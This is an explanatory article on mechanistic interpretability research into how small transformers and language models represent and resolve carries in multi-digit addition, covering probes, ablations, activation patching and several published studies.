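# How Transformers Handle Carries and Partial Sums in Addition

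## Column sums, carries and what it takes to locate one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It writes text, including numbers, in small pieces from left to right. After the prompt "147 + 255 =", it writes the 4 of 402 first, then the 0, then the 2. Schoolchildren learn to add from right to left because each column can send a carry to the column on its left. A transformer that gets the 4 right has therefore accounted for carries from two columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, have looked for those carries in the computations.

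Addition suits researchers because they can check their work. For most tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so a mechanism that someone claims to have found in a network may be an artefact of the search. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) point out in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that with addition anyone can compute the right answer, write down at least one exact method and see which sums are hard for it. A trained network may still use a different valid method, so researchers have to examine the network itself to find out.

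### The column algorithm

Number the columns from the right, starting at zero, so that column i holds the digits standing for 10^i and column 0 holds the units. The numbers to be added are the operands, and k is how many there are. The column sum t_i is the sum of the operands' digits in column i, before any carry. The incoming carry c_i is the amount that arrives in column i from the columns to its right. Two formulas then give the digit s_i of the answer and the carry that moves on:

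s_i = (t_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = floor((t_i + c_i) / 10)

The first keeps the last digit of the total and the second keeps everything in front of it. Nothing arrives in the units column, so c_0 = 0, and any carry out of the leftmost column becomes the leading digit of the answer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the algorithm in this form and apply it to 147 + 255:

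| Column | Digits | t_i | c_i | t_i + c_i | s_i | c_(i+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 7, 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In 147 + 253 = 400, the hundreds digits add up to 3, but the answer begins with 4. In 147 + 252 = 399, the answer begins with 3. Changing the units digit by 1 changes the first digit of the answer, two columns away, because the tens digits add up to exactly 9, so a carry from the units makes the tens carry into the hundreds.

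When two numbers are added, the carry into any column is 0 or 1. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more produces a carry regardless of the incoming carry. A column that sums to 8 or less never produces one, because an incoming carry can raise its total only to 9. A column that sums to exactly 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Quirke and colleagues label these cases 1, 0 and U, for uncertain. Their rule for combining them is equivalent to finding the nearest column to the right that does not sum to 9. The incoming carry is 1 if that column sums to 10 or more, and 0 if it sums to 8 or less. If every column to the right sums to 9, the incoming carry is 0, because the units column receives no carry.

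A carry chain is a run of columns through which a carry must pass. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units produce a carry (5 + 8 = 13) and both of the other columns sum to 9, so the carry passes through them and becomes the leading 1. Long chains are rare in random sums. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry, 45 stop one and 10 pass one on, so three columns in a row all pass a carry on about once in a thousand times. A model can therefore score well on random problems while handling chains badly, and researchers who want to study chains have to build test sets full of them.

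The maximum carry grows with the number of operands. With k operands, the digits in a column sum to at most 9k. If the incoming carry is at most k − 1, the total is at most 10k − 1, so the outgoing carry is also at most k − 1. The units column has no incoming carry, so this bound holds for every column. Baeumel and colleagues give the maximum as floor(9k/10), which equals k − 1 for up to ten operands. For eleven operands it gives 9, which is correct only for the carry out of the units column. In the tens column, eleven 9s plus an incoming carry of 9 make 108, so the next carry is 10.

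The division into making, blocking and passing also gets less clean, because the size of the incoming carry now matters. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28, so the outgoing carry is 2 if the incoming carry is 0 or 1, and 3 if it is 2 or 3. The units digits sum to 21 and produce a carry of 2, which makes the hundreds digit 9. If the units had summed to slightly less, to 19 for example, the hundreds digit would have been 8. With four operands, any column sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 is sensitive in this way, whereas with two operands only a sum of 9 is.

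### Writing the answer from the left

Someone who adds from right to left has each carry ready by the time the next column needs it. A model that writes the answer from left to right needs the resolved carry, the carry's value once every column to the right has been accounted for, before it can produce the leading digit. Every digit of every operand is already in the prompt, but the model must work out the resolved carry within a single forward pass, one run through the network's fixed stack of layers.

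The number of columns needed to determine a carry depends on the numbers being added. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, checking the tens column is enough, because the tens sum to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255 the tens sum to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. In general, the digit in column i can depend on all i columns to its right. A model's lookahead is the number of these columns it takes into account when it writes a digit. Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models trained on general text have a lookahead of just one.

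The first digit of the answer is the hardest, and later digits can be easier because the model's input then includes the digits it has already written. Suppose the answer is 402, the hundreds digits sum to 3 and the tens digits sum to 9. Once the model has written the 4, its input implies that a carry came into the hundreds. Since the tens digits sum to only 9, there must also have been a carry from the units. A model could in principle infer the carry into the tens from the 4 it has already written, so a correct tens digit is poor evidence that it recomputed the units carry to write that digit.

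Carry handling also depends on the size of a model's tokens, the chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary that it reads and writes. Of the three open models Baeumel and colleagues compared, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B give each digit its own token, while Llama-3-8B usually groups digits in threes. Llama-3 therefore writes 402 as one token and has to compute all three digits, including any carries, at once. The left-to-right problem returns with longer numbers. In 231234 + 124514 = 355748, Llama-3 writes 355 before 748, but the last digit of 355 depends on whether the hundreds column, which is in the second token, produces a carry.

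### The parts of a transformer

To ask where a carry is, one needs a rough map of the places where it could be. At each token position the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, that every layer reads from and adds to. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer makes two additions to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field (leaving aside a rescaling step):

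h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. In a model that generates text from left to right, a head can use information only from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

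The two digits of a column belong to different operands, so they sit at different token positions. An MLP acts on one position at a time, so it cannot add the digits until attention heads have brought them, or something computed from them, to the same position. Explaining how a transformer carries therefore requires identifying which heads move what information, and at which position the column sum is compared with 10.

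Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions, a researcher can also experiment by removing or replacing one component's contribution on a given input (its activation) and letting the rest of the network run as usual.

### Reading a carry and removing one

The simplest way to look for a carry is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from activations. One might record the residual stream at the "=" sign for several thousand sums, label each with its true c_1, and fit a linear classifier. If it predicts c_1 well on new sums, the activations contain information about c_1.

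A network's activations may contain a partial sum that the network never uses. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Its three internal units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output copies the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y perfectly on every input, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. Setting it to 9 or 1,000 leaves the output at 6. The probe result alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the network adds x and y first and then adds z.

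Arithmetic is especially prone to a second problem, in which the probe computes the carry itself instead of reading it from the activations. Suppose the activations hold the two units digits, each as a magnitude along some direction, but not the carry. A linear probe can add the two magnitudes, compare the result with 9.5, and predict c_1 without error. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that a representation encodes from one that can merely be computed from it, and they recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels. Those precautions help when a probe is too powerful, but they do little here because even the simplest probe can compute a carry.

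Trained networks can also contain information that they don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, yet replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed probe doesn't prove that activations are irrelevant. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in truthful and deceptive answers to factual questions, where many of the features that a probe relied on did not drive the model's behaviour. Probes are still an easy way to decide which activations to investigate.

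Showing that a network uses a component requires changing that component and observing the effect. Ablation does this by replacing the component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the network then fails on sums with a carry but still solves sums without one, the component was probably necessary for carrying. An average over many sums mixes runs with and without a carry, and the network may treat it as either, so the choice of replacement matters. Redundancy is a bigger problem, because when two heads deliver the same carry, removing one may change nothing. Quirke and colleagues found this in their small addition models, where no single component was necessary.

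Ablation is also imprecise. If removing a head makes the model get the tens digit of the answer wrong, the head might have supplied the carry, the tens digits of the numbers being added, or just the information that the tens digit comes next.

### Swapping a carry

An interchange intervention is more specific. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves an activation, then runs it on another input, the base, with the saved activation in place of the one the network would have computed. Many papers call this activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two names as synonyms, although some authors count ablation as patching too. The method's strength is that a hypothesis about what the activation stands for predicts the exact answer the network should now give.

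Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with the sum of three numbers. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. If some location holds the running total of the first two numbers, the swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum of either input. In the tiny network described above, the same swap on the first unit leaves the output at 6, so the hypothesis fails even though it had passed the probe.

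To test for a carry, suppose the base is 243 + 314 = 557, which has no carries, and the source is 318 + 427 = 745, where the units sum to 15 and produce a carry of 1 into the tens. A researcher who suspects that a certain activation holds this carry, c_1, replaces its value in the base with its value from the source. If the activation does hold c_1, the base's tens digit should rise from 5 to 6, making the answer 567. The units digit should stay at 7 because the swap doesn't change the units sum, and the hundreds digit should stay at 5 because a tens total of 6 is too small to produce a carry.

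Other hypotheses about the same activation predict other answers:

| What the swap really moved | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 557 |
| The carry into the tens (c_1 = 1) | 567 |
| The units column sum (t_0 = 15), along with everything that follows from it | 565 |
| The tens column sum (t_1 = 3) | 537 |
| The finished tens digit (s_1 = 4) | 547 |
| The whole answer | 745 |

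An answer of 567 is strong evidence because no addition problem in the experiment has that answer and the rival explanations all predict different ones. An answer of 547 is less informative because the network would also give it if the activation held the tens column sum and the carry separately and the swap moved both.

The choice of source determines whether the experiment can distinguish a carry from a digit of the answer. The source 248 + 314 = 562 would not allow this, although it looks like a tidier control because it differs from the base in only one digit. Its units digits sum to 12 and send a carry, and its tens digits sum to 5, just as in the base. Swapping only the carry should therefore give 567, and so should copying the finished tens digit, 6. In general, a swapped carry gives the tens digit (t_1 of the base + c_1 of the source) mod 10, and a copied digit gives (t_1 of the source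 + c_1 of the source) mod 10. The two predictions differ only if the tens column sums of base and source have different last digits.

The base and source must also differ in whether they have a carry. If neither has one, a successful swap and a swap with no effect both leave the answer at 557. Such pairs are useful as controls. Quirke and colleagues ran both kinds and found that swaps which changed the deciding carry flipped only the affected digit of the answer, while swaps between sums of the same class did not flip it.

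Interchange accuracy, a common summary score, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this score and introduces distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in activation space to swap. The units make a carry in 45 per cent of cases, so if bases and sources are drawn at random, the two sums agree on c_1 with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.505. Whenever they agree, the predicted answer is the base's own. A location with no connection to carrying would therefore score about 50 per cent on a model that adds correctly, and a reported 60 per cent on random pairs would be little evidence that a location represents the carry.

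The effect of swapping a carry also depends on the base problem and the timing of the swap. In 243 + 354 = 597, the tens sum to 9, so swapping in a carry from the units should change both the tens and hundreds digits, giving 607. To see the hundreds digit change, the researcher has to intervene before the network writes it. If only one of the two digits changes, the network may keep separate copies of the carry for separate digits, which the column algorithm does not require.

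A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effect measured by activation patching in a transformer includes an interaction term, which depends on the state of the rest of the network. For example, two heads might both signal a carry into the tens, with a later MLP that adds 1 if either of them does. Swapping one head's output from "no carry" to "carry" would then change the tens digit, but swapping it from "carry" to "no carry" would have no effect, because the other head still signals the carry. The head has the same role in both experiments, but a researcher who ran only the second would have wrongly ruled it out.

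## How small transformers detect a carry in a single column

Early studies of carrying used networks small enough for researchers to remove parts one at a time and see which sums went wrong. Two of these studies, on different kinds of transformer, found the same basic operations: adding the two digits in a column while ignoring carries, and checking whether their sum is at least 10.

### One layer, one digit at a time

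Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a decoder, the left-to-right kind of transformer used in language models, to add two five-digit numbers. It had one layer and three attention heads. Each digit was a separate token, and the answer always had six digits, so 11111 + 22222 gave 033333. The training data covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems, too few for memorised answers to explain the model's low error rate.

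Quirke and Barez first wrote down what any correct method would have to work out. Two of their subtasks need only the digits of one column:

Base Add_i = t_i mod 10

Make Carry_i = 1 if t_i ≥ 10, otherwise 0

For the units of 147 + 255, Base Add gives 2 and Make Carry gives 1. For the tens, which sum to 9, they give 9 and 0. A third subtask, Make Sum 9, checks whether a column sums to 9.

The training curves suggested that the model learned each digit of the answer more or less separately. It first learned the units digit, which never receives a carry. For the tens, hundreds and thousands, it became accurate first on sums without carries, then on sums with them.

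The attention patterns suggested how the trained model works. From the "=" sign onwards, the heads move through the columns from left to right, and at each step they attend to the digits of three neighbouring columns. When the model computes the thousands digit, one head attends to the thousands and supplies Base Add. Another attends to the hundreds and reports whether they make a carry or sum to 9. The remaining head attends to the tens and reports whether they make a carry. The MLP then combines the three results:

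s_i = (Base Add_i + Make Carry_(i−1) + Make Sum 9_(i−1) × Make Carry_(i−2)) mod 10

For the next digit, every head moves one column to the right and the process repeats. No information passes from one digit's calculation to the next, which is why Quirke and Barez describe the calculations as parallel streams. They suggest that the MLP works as a lookup table with 60 entries, one for each combination of ten Base Add values, three states of the neighbouring column and two states of the column beyond it, but they say they haven't proved this experimentally.

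The model could start adding the leftmost column as soon as it reads the first digit of the second operand, but it doesn't start until the "=". Quirke and Barez found this by wiping out the activations at one position at a time and measuring the loss, which rises as the model gives the right digit less probability. Wiping out positions before the "=" left the average loss at 0.07, below their cut-off of 0.08. Wiping out the "=" or any of the five positions after it raised the loss to between 0.32 and 1.18. The model therefore does all its useful computation in these six steps, and it computes each digit at the last position before that digit appears. Removing the attention heads' output at a single step usually made only one digit wrong. At the step that produces the second digit, 97 wrong answers had an error in that digit alone, and the next most common pattern of errors occurred seven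 times.

Quirke and Barez also ablated the heads one by one. On sums without carries, replacing the Base Add head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing this to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence for the Base Add head's role, but the evidence for the two carry heads is weaker. Removing the head that checks the neighbouring column hurt performance more than removing the one that checks the column beyond it. This fits the account, since the nearer column matters more often, but other ways of splitting the task between the heads would produce the same order.

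The match between heads and subtasks is also partly due to the choice of model. Quirke and Barez trained models with two, three and four heads, and studied the three-head version because its attention patterns were the easiest to read. In the two-head model, one head seemed to handle several tasks, and in the four-head model, two heads seemed to share a task. A second three-head model with a different random seed and training algorithm behaved much like the first. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, also found separate heads in a one-layer decoder for adding digits and using carries.

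### Two layers: add the digits, then add the carry

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, mainly studied encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The models had two layers with two heads each, and they added three-digit numbers with totals below 1000. Each problem ended in three "=" signs, where the model produced the hundreds, tens and units of the answer all at once. Kruthoff trained six models on 30 per cent of the roughly 500,000 possible sums, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

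In the first layer, attention copies one digit of a column to the position of the other. The residual stream still holds the other digit there, so adding the copy produces a sum. When Kruthoff removed the residual stream's contribution, average accuracy fell to 13 per cent. Kruthoff then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most. After the first layer, the main direction separated columns that sum to 10 or more from columns that sum to less, which is the same distinction as Make Carry.

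The second layer's attention moves information about each column to the output position of the column on its left. The main direction of the activations at that position separated output digits that should receive a carry from the rest. So the first layer represents whether a column produces a carry, and the second whether it receives one. After the final MLP, the activations were grouped by answer digit instead.

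Such groupings have the same weakness as a probe, so Kruthoff ablated the more important head of the second layer (which the paper calls the decision head) and the final MLP by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the share of correct digits, averaged over the six models.

| Columns that sum to 10 or more | Hundreds digit, no decision head | Tens digit, no decision head | Hundreds digit, no final MLP | Tens digit, no final MLP |
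|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tens only | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Units only, tens sum to 8 or less | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Tens and units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Units only, tens sum to 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Without the decision head, every digit that needed a carry still got one, but digits that needed no carry were correct only 31 to 58 per cent of the time and otherwise exactly 1 too high. Without the final MLP, digits that needed no carry stayed mostly correct, but those that needed one were correct at most 14 per cent of the time, and nearly all the errors were 1 too low. The MLP evidently adds the 1, and the head's signal stops it from doing so when no carry is due. Without the head, results on digits that needed no carry varied by about 0.38 between models, so some models added unwanted carries far more often than others.

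To find the neurons responsible, Kruthoff compared each neuron's activation on sums with and without carries, and picked out those that were more active for at least one type of carry. In one model, these were about 86 of the final MLP's 128 neurons. Removing them made every digit that needed a carry 1 too low and left every other digit correct. However, 86 neurons are two-thirds of the layer, and removing the whole layer had already left most of the other digits correct. The method was more useful in larger models. In most runs with 1,024 neurons, removing the entire MLP damaged every kind of sum, but Kruthoff could still pick out about 650 neurons that mattered for carrying. In a model with 512 neurons, removing 282 cut accuracy on digits that needed a carry to between 3 and 23 per cent and left the other digits at 100 per cent.

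In three-layer models, the final MLP also did most of the carrying, but Kruthoff found no single decision head, and the second and third layers seemed to share that role. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives another reason not to expect every model to have the same layout. It compares two four-layer models that both add two-digit numbers correctly. In one, whose training penalised dense attention, the first layer attends to the digits of a column and the second attends to the carry only when the sum needs it. The other, an ordinary transformer, spreads its attention widely over the tokens.

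### From encoders to language models

Kruthoff also trained small decoders on the three-digit sums and found nearly the same arrangement. A decoder's first layer has to combine the digits of a column at the second operand, because the first operand's positions can't receive information from later tokens. In the second layer, one head brought the current column's sum to the answer and the other brought information about the column to the right. Removing the head for the right-hand column made the model always add a carry, while removing the one for the current column reduced accuracy on sums with carries to 34 per cent. Removing about 92 neurons from the final MLP didn't affect digits that needed no carry, but the model then got digits that needed one right at most 27 per cent of the time.

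Kruthoff then tested three open language models from 2023, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, on 1,000 four-digit sums. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. Alpaca solved 33 per cent of the sums, Llemma 87 per cent and Zephyr 85 per cent. Between 164 and 239 heads in each model showed at least part of the column-by-column attention pattern. Kruthoff tried removing different pairs of the eight heads that showed the pattern most often until accuracy fell. Removing the chosen pair lowered accuracy to 17 per cent in Alpaca and 30 per cent in Llemma. In Zephyr, removing either of two pairs lowered it to about 35 per cent.

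Those drops show that the heads matter for addition, but they are weak evidence about carrying, because a model that can no longer fetch the right digits will also fail on sums without carries. The evidence about carries comes mainly from Llemma's activations. From about layer 15, the activations separated columns that sum to 10 or more from those that don't. At layer 25, for the third digit of the answer, the MLP rearranged the activations according to whether a carry was due. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right because it is a correlation that resembles what the small models do.

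### Seeing every column and writing the first digit

By the time a decoder reaches the "=" sign, it can see all the columns, as an encoder can. The two differ in what the earlier positions can compute. Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) prove in *ENTP* that one-layer encoders and decoders are equivalent when both generate text token by token, since the position that makes the prediction can attend to everything before it in either design. With more layers, this equivalence no longer holds. In an encoder, the position of a hundreds digit can gather information about the tens in the first layer and pass it on in the second. In a decoder, the second operand's hundreds digit comes before its tens digit, so only a later position can combine the two columns.

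Kruthoff's encoders differ from decoders even more in the order of their output. The encoders produce all their digits at once, while a decoder must produce the first digit before the others. In Quirke and Barez's five-digit sums, that first digit is the carry out of the leftmost column. Their model used all three heads at the "=" sign and had unusually low loss on the first two digits of the answer, but they did not work out how it predicted them. Kruthoff's three-digit totals stay below 1000, so those models never had to produce a leading carry digit, and their perfect scores don't by themselves show that encoders add better.

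Kruthoff's attempt to extend the models to longer numbers offers a fairer comparison. With 100 six-digit sums mixed into the three-digit training set, an encoder reached 93 per cent on six-digit addition. Decoders given 500 such sums reached 59 per cent and became worse at three-digit addition.

### When the next column sums to 9

A check on a single column misses the carry when the column's digits sum to 9 and it receives a 1 from the column to its right. In later work on larger models, Quirke and colleagues illustrate this failure in the one-layer model with 555 + 446 = 1001, giving its prediction as 0901. The units sum to 11, so the units digit is 1 and the tens receive a carry, which turns their 9 into a 0. But the tens digits themselves sum to 9, so Make Carry produces no carry into the hundreds. The hundreds digits also sum to 9, so the hundreds digit stays 9 and the leading digit stays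 0.

The formula from the 2023 study gives a different wrong answer, 0001. It includes Make Sum 9 for the neighbouring column, so the carry passes through the tens into the hundreds but no further. The formula has a lookahead of two columns, whereas a lookahead of one would produce 0901.

The error rates support the formula. With random digits, a method that uses only Base Add and Make Carry gets about 17 per cent of five-digit sums wrong. Adding the check for one intervening 9 lowers that to 1.35 per cent, because the method then fails only when a carry has to pass through at least two columns. Quirke and colleagues retrained the one-layer model and counted 12,621 errors per million sums, or 1.26 per cent. If their test sums were random, this is close to the formula's rate, and 0901 is better read as an example of single-column carrying than as the model's typical mistake.

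Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would have trouble with long chains of carries. Their tests confirmed this, as the model handled 45 + 55 = 100 but was unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000. This supports their account better than the head ablations do. They had already added extra chained carries to the training data, so a lack of practice doesn't fully explain the failure. Quirke and colleagues found that adding even more made training faster but didn't lower the final loss. Using four or five heads in the single layer didn't help, nor did giving the model more steps between the question and the answer. Qiu and colleagues attribute the trouble in their own one-layer model to heads that each concentrate on only three adjacent digits, too few for a long chain.

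Kruthoff's three-digit sums could not expose this limit. Their totals stay below 1000, so a carry can pass through the tens but never through the hundreds, and a lookahead of two columns is always enough. A two-layer encoder that Kruthoff trained on four-digit sums also reached perfect accuracy, although some of those sums send a carry through two columns that each sum to 9. Activations in the three-digit encoders hint at how a network might manage this, because the first layer had already separated columns that sum to 9 from the rest. A yes-or-no carry signal cannot express this third state.

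## How small transformers resolve long carry chains

Two-layer transformers can add numbers even when a carry passes through every column, which the one-layer model couldn't do reliably. In the 2026 revision of their study, Quirke and colleagues explain this with a carry signal that has three values instead of two, and test the explanation by intervening on the networks.

### A carry signal with three values

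The method starts with each column's label, 1, 0 or U (uncertain), which Quirke and colleagues call ST:

ST_i = 1 if t_i ≥ 10

ST_i = 0 if t_i ≤ 8

ST_i = U if t_i = 9

A rule called TriAdd combines a column's value, a, with the value from its right, b:

TriAdd(a, b) = a if a is 0 or 1

TriAdd(a, b) = b if a is U

Applying this rule all the way down to the units gives SV_i, the resolved carry out of column i:

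SV_i = TriAdd(ST_i, SV_(i−1))

For the units, SV_0 equals ST_0, except that U counts as 0. In the notation of the column algorithm, SV_i is c_(i+1). Each digit of the answer is (Base Add_i + SV_(i−1)) mod 10, and the leading digit is the resolved carry out of the leftmost column.

For 555 + 448 = 1003, the values are:

| Column | Digits | t_i | Base Add_i | ST_i | SV_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
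| 2 (hundreds) | 5, 4 | 9 | 9 | U | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 5, 4 | 9 | 9 | U | 1 |
| 0 (units) | 5, 8 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A model that writes from the left needs SV_2 first. The hundreds and tens both give U, so the leading digit could still be 0 or 1, but the units give 1, so it is 1. The hundreds digit is (9 + 1) mod 10 = 0, the tens digit is 0 for the same reason, and the units digit is 3. In 555 + 443, the units sum to 8, so the same steps give a leading 0 and the answer 0998.

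TriAdd gives the same result however one groups the columns. Combining the hundreds with the tens and then combining the result with the units works as well as starting from the units, so a network can handle different stretches of a chain at the same time. Engineers use an equivalent operation in carry-lookahead adders, circuits that work out carries in advance instead of waiting for each column to finish. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that a transformer can't loop over all the columns in a single forward pass, but that the carry loop is simple enough to run in parallel, and gives a program that does so. This program is much longer than the one for writing the answer from the units upwards.

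### Training on long chains

Since long chains are rare in random sums, Quirke and colleagues drew 60 per cent of the training data from known hard cases and left the rest random. To make a chain more likely, they changed randomly chosen digits of one operand so that those columns summed to 9. Changing 527 + 148 to 527 + 178, for example, makes the carry from the units pass through the tens. Each training run used between one and four million problems, with a fresh batch at every step.

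They trained 46 models this way on numbers with five to 15 digits. Sixteen models only added, seven only subtracted, and 23 "mixed" models did both. Forty-three had two or three layers, one had a single layer, and two had four. Twenty-nine made fewer than ten errors per million on each operation they had learned: 13 of the adders, two of the subtractors and 14 of the mixed models. The adders in this group handled numbers of up to 13 digits. A 14-digit adder made 199 errors per million, while a 15-digit one that trained for longer made ten.

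Such error rates are weaker evidence about long chains than they seem. On random 13-digit sums, a model that failed every time a carry had to pass through six or more columns would make only about three errors per million. Even a perfect score on a million sums would not rule out such a model, because that score is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 3.7 errors per million. To show that a model can resolve chains of any length, researchers have to test those chains directly or find out how the model handles them.

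The one-layer model's failure had already shown that the enriched data wasn't enough without a second layer. Two layers with two heads each also failed. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers and three heads. Even when a network is capable of the task, its training data can determine whether it succeeds. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, models received markers that labelled the columns and wrote their answers from the left. After training on random sums, they could add numbers longer than any in training, but not when the carry chain was also longer than any in training. When every chain length had an equal share of the training data, the models could add those numbers too.

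Other training methods can partly make up for a shortage of long carry chains. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learned to add numbers of up to ten digits and then trained on their own answers to longer sums, up to 19 digits. These models rarely if ever saw a long chain, but when a carry ran through all 20 digits, those that wrote the answer from the left still got 80 per cent of sums right, and those that wrote the units first got nearly all of them right.

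### Finding the parts

Quirke and colleagues call one attention head or one MLP at one token position a node. A five-digit adder with two layers and three heads has 152 nodes, eight at each of 19 positions. To find out what each node does, they described each subtask as a set of conditions. For example, a node that computes ST for the tens has to attend to both tens digits, and removing it has to cause errors in the expected answer digits on the expected kinds of sum. Other conditions specify the order of the subtasks, because a network has to classify every column before it can reliably predict the leading digit. A program then searched the models for nodes that met the conditions and found the same set of subtasks in every accurate model.

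One six-digit adder classifies columns in a different order from addition on paper. Its first layer classifies the hundreds and tens at the second operand's tens digit, and the thousands at the units digit. At the "=" it classifies the units, and the tens again, and at the plus sign that opens the answer it classifies the two leftmost columns. This order works because ST for one column doesn't depend on any other column, and all the values are ready by the time the model writes the leading digit.

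A search like this shows that the parts could be there better than it shows how they work together. A network with well over a hundred nodes has many candidates, and a node that attends to the right digits may still compute something slightly different from ST. Quirke and colleagues therefore ran their full set of causal tests on four models: a six-digit adder, a six-digit mixed model, and the eight-digit versions of both. Their evidence for the other accurate models comes mainly from the search and from ablation, and their maps of larger models are less detailed.

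They also tried to write out a five-digit adder's algorithm node by node, but experiments contradicted their first two attempts. They turned the third into a Python program that solved a million sums without error, which confirms that the arithmetic is right but not that the network works that way. According to this third version, the model resolves the carry out of the tens at the last digit of the second operand, and a first-layer head at the "=" then combines it with ST for the hundreds and thousands. That second step can't be right as written, because a first-layer head can read only the tokens and their positions, not what the first layer has computed elsewhere. Only the second layer can collect those results, which is a good reason to expect one layer to fail on long chains. The newer probing results fit this better, since they place the resolved carry in the second layer, at the positions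 where the model produces the answer.

### Swapping the deciding carry

In the four main examples, Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between sums whose chains ended differently. For example, the base sum might be 555 + 448 = 1003 and the source sum 255 + 441 = 696. In the base, a carry from the units passes through the tens to the hundreds. In the source, the tens also sum to 9, but the units sum to only 6, so no carry reaches the hundreds. Replacing only the base's carry into the hundreds with the source's, after the model has written the leading 1, should change the hundreds digit from 0 to 9. Copying the source's finished digit would give 6. If the model also delivers a separate carry to each digit, the tens digit should stay at 0 and the answer should be 1903, which is wrong for both sums.

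The swaps changed only the affected digit, as the algorithm predicts. The control swaps used sources with different digits but the same deciding carry (such as 255 + 448 = 703), and they didn't change that digit. This shows that not every disturbance at that point in the network changes the answer.

They then narrowed the intervention with path patching, which changes one node's input to a particular later node and leaves its other effects in place. The later node was a last-layer MLP they call the combiner, which puts the carry together with the column's own digit sum. More than one path into the combiner conveyed the deciding carry specifically.

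Researchers tested how the combiner uses its carry input by moving that input gradually from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The combiner's output changed little at first, then switched abruptly. They found the same step in adders for five, six, eight, ten and 13 digits, and in mixed models. A step in the combiner's own output is more informative than a jump in the written digit, which has to change all at once. It means that the MLP turns a continuous signal into a yes-or-no decision and that small errors in the signal don't reach the answer.

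These experiments don't cover the step that makes long carry chains hard. In 555 + 448, the network has to pass over two uncertain columns and use the units column to determine the carry. An attention head might find the nearest column that isn't uncertain, or MLPs might apply TriAdd in stages. Quirke and colleagues show that the combiner receives and uses the resolved carry, but they say they haven't established that any single head selects the deciding digit.

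### Why removing one part at a time fails

Ablation gave a less clear result than swapping. Removing a single carry node often did little, while removing all the nodes with the same function did much more damage. This difference grew as the numbers lengthened from five digits to 13. Since longer sums leave a network less spare capacity, Quirke and colleagues conclude that the redundancy isn't just spare capacity in networks with an easy task.

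When either of two heads can deliver a carry, removing them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this kind of arrangement an OR gate. They prove that removing components from a working run can't find every part of an OR gate. Restoring components in a corrupted run does find every part, because any one path is enough to restore the output. But this second method misses parts of AND gates, where several components have to work together, so they recommend using both.

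Sometimes the second component matters only once the first has been removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Three attention heads normally supply the name. The model prefers the right name to the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for components whose removal has become more harmful. This method ranks a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model.

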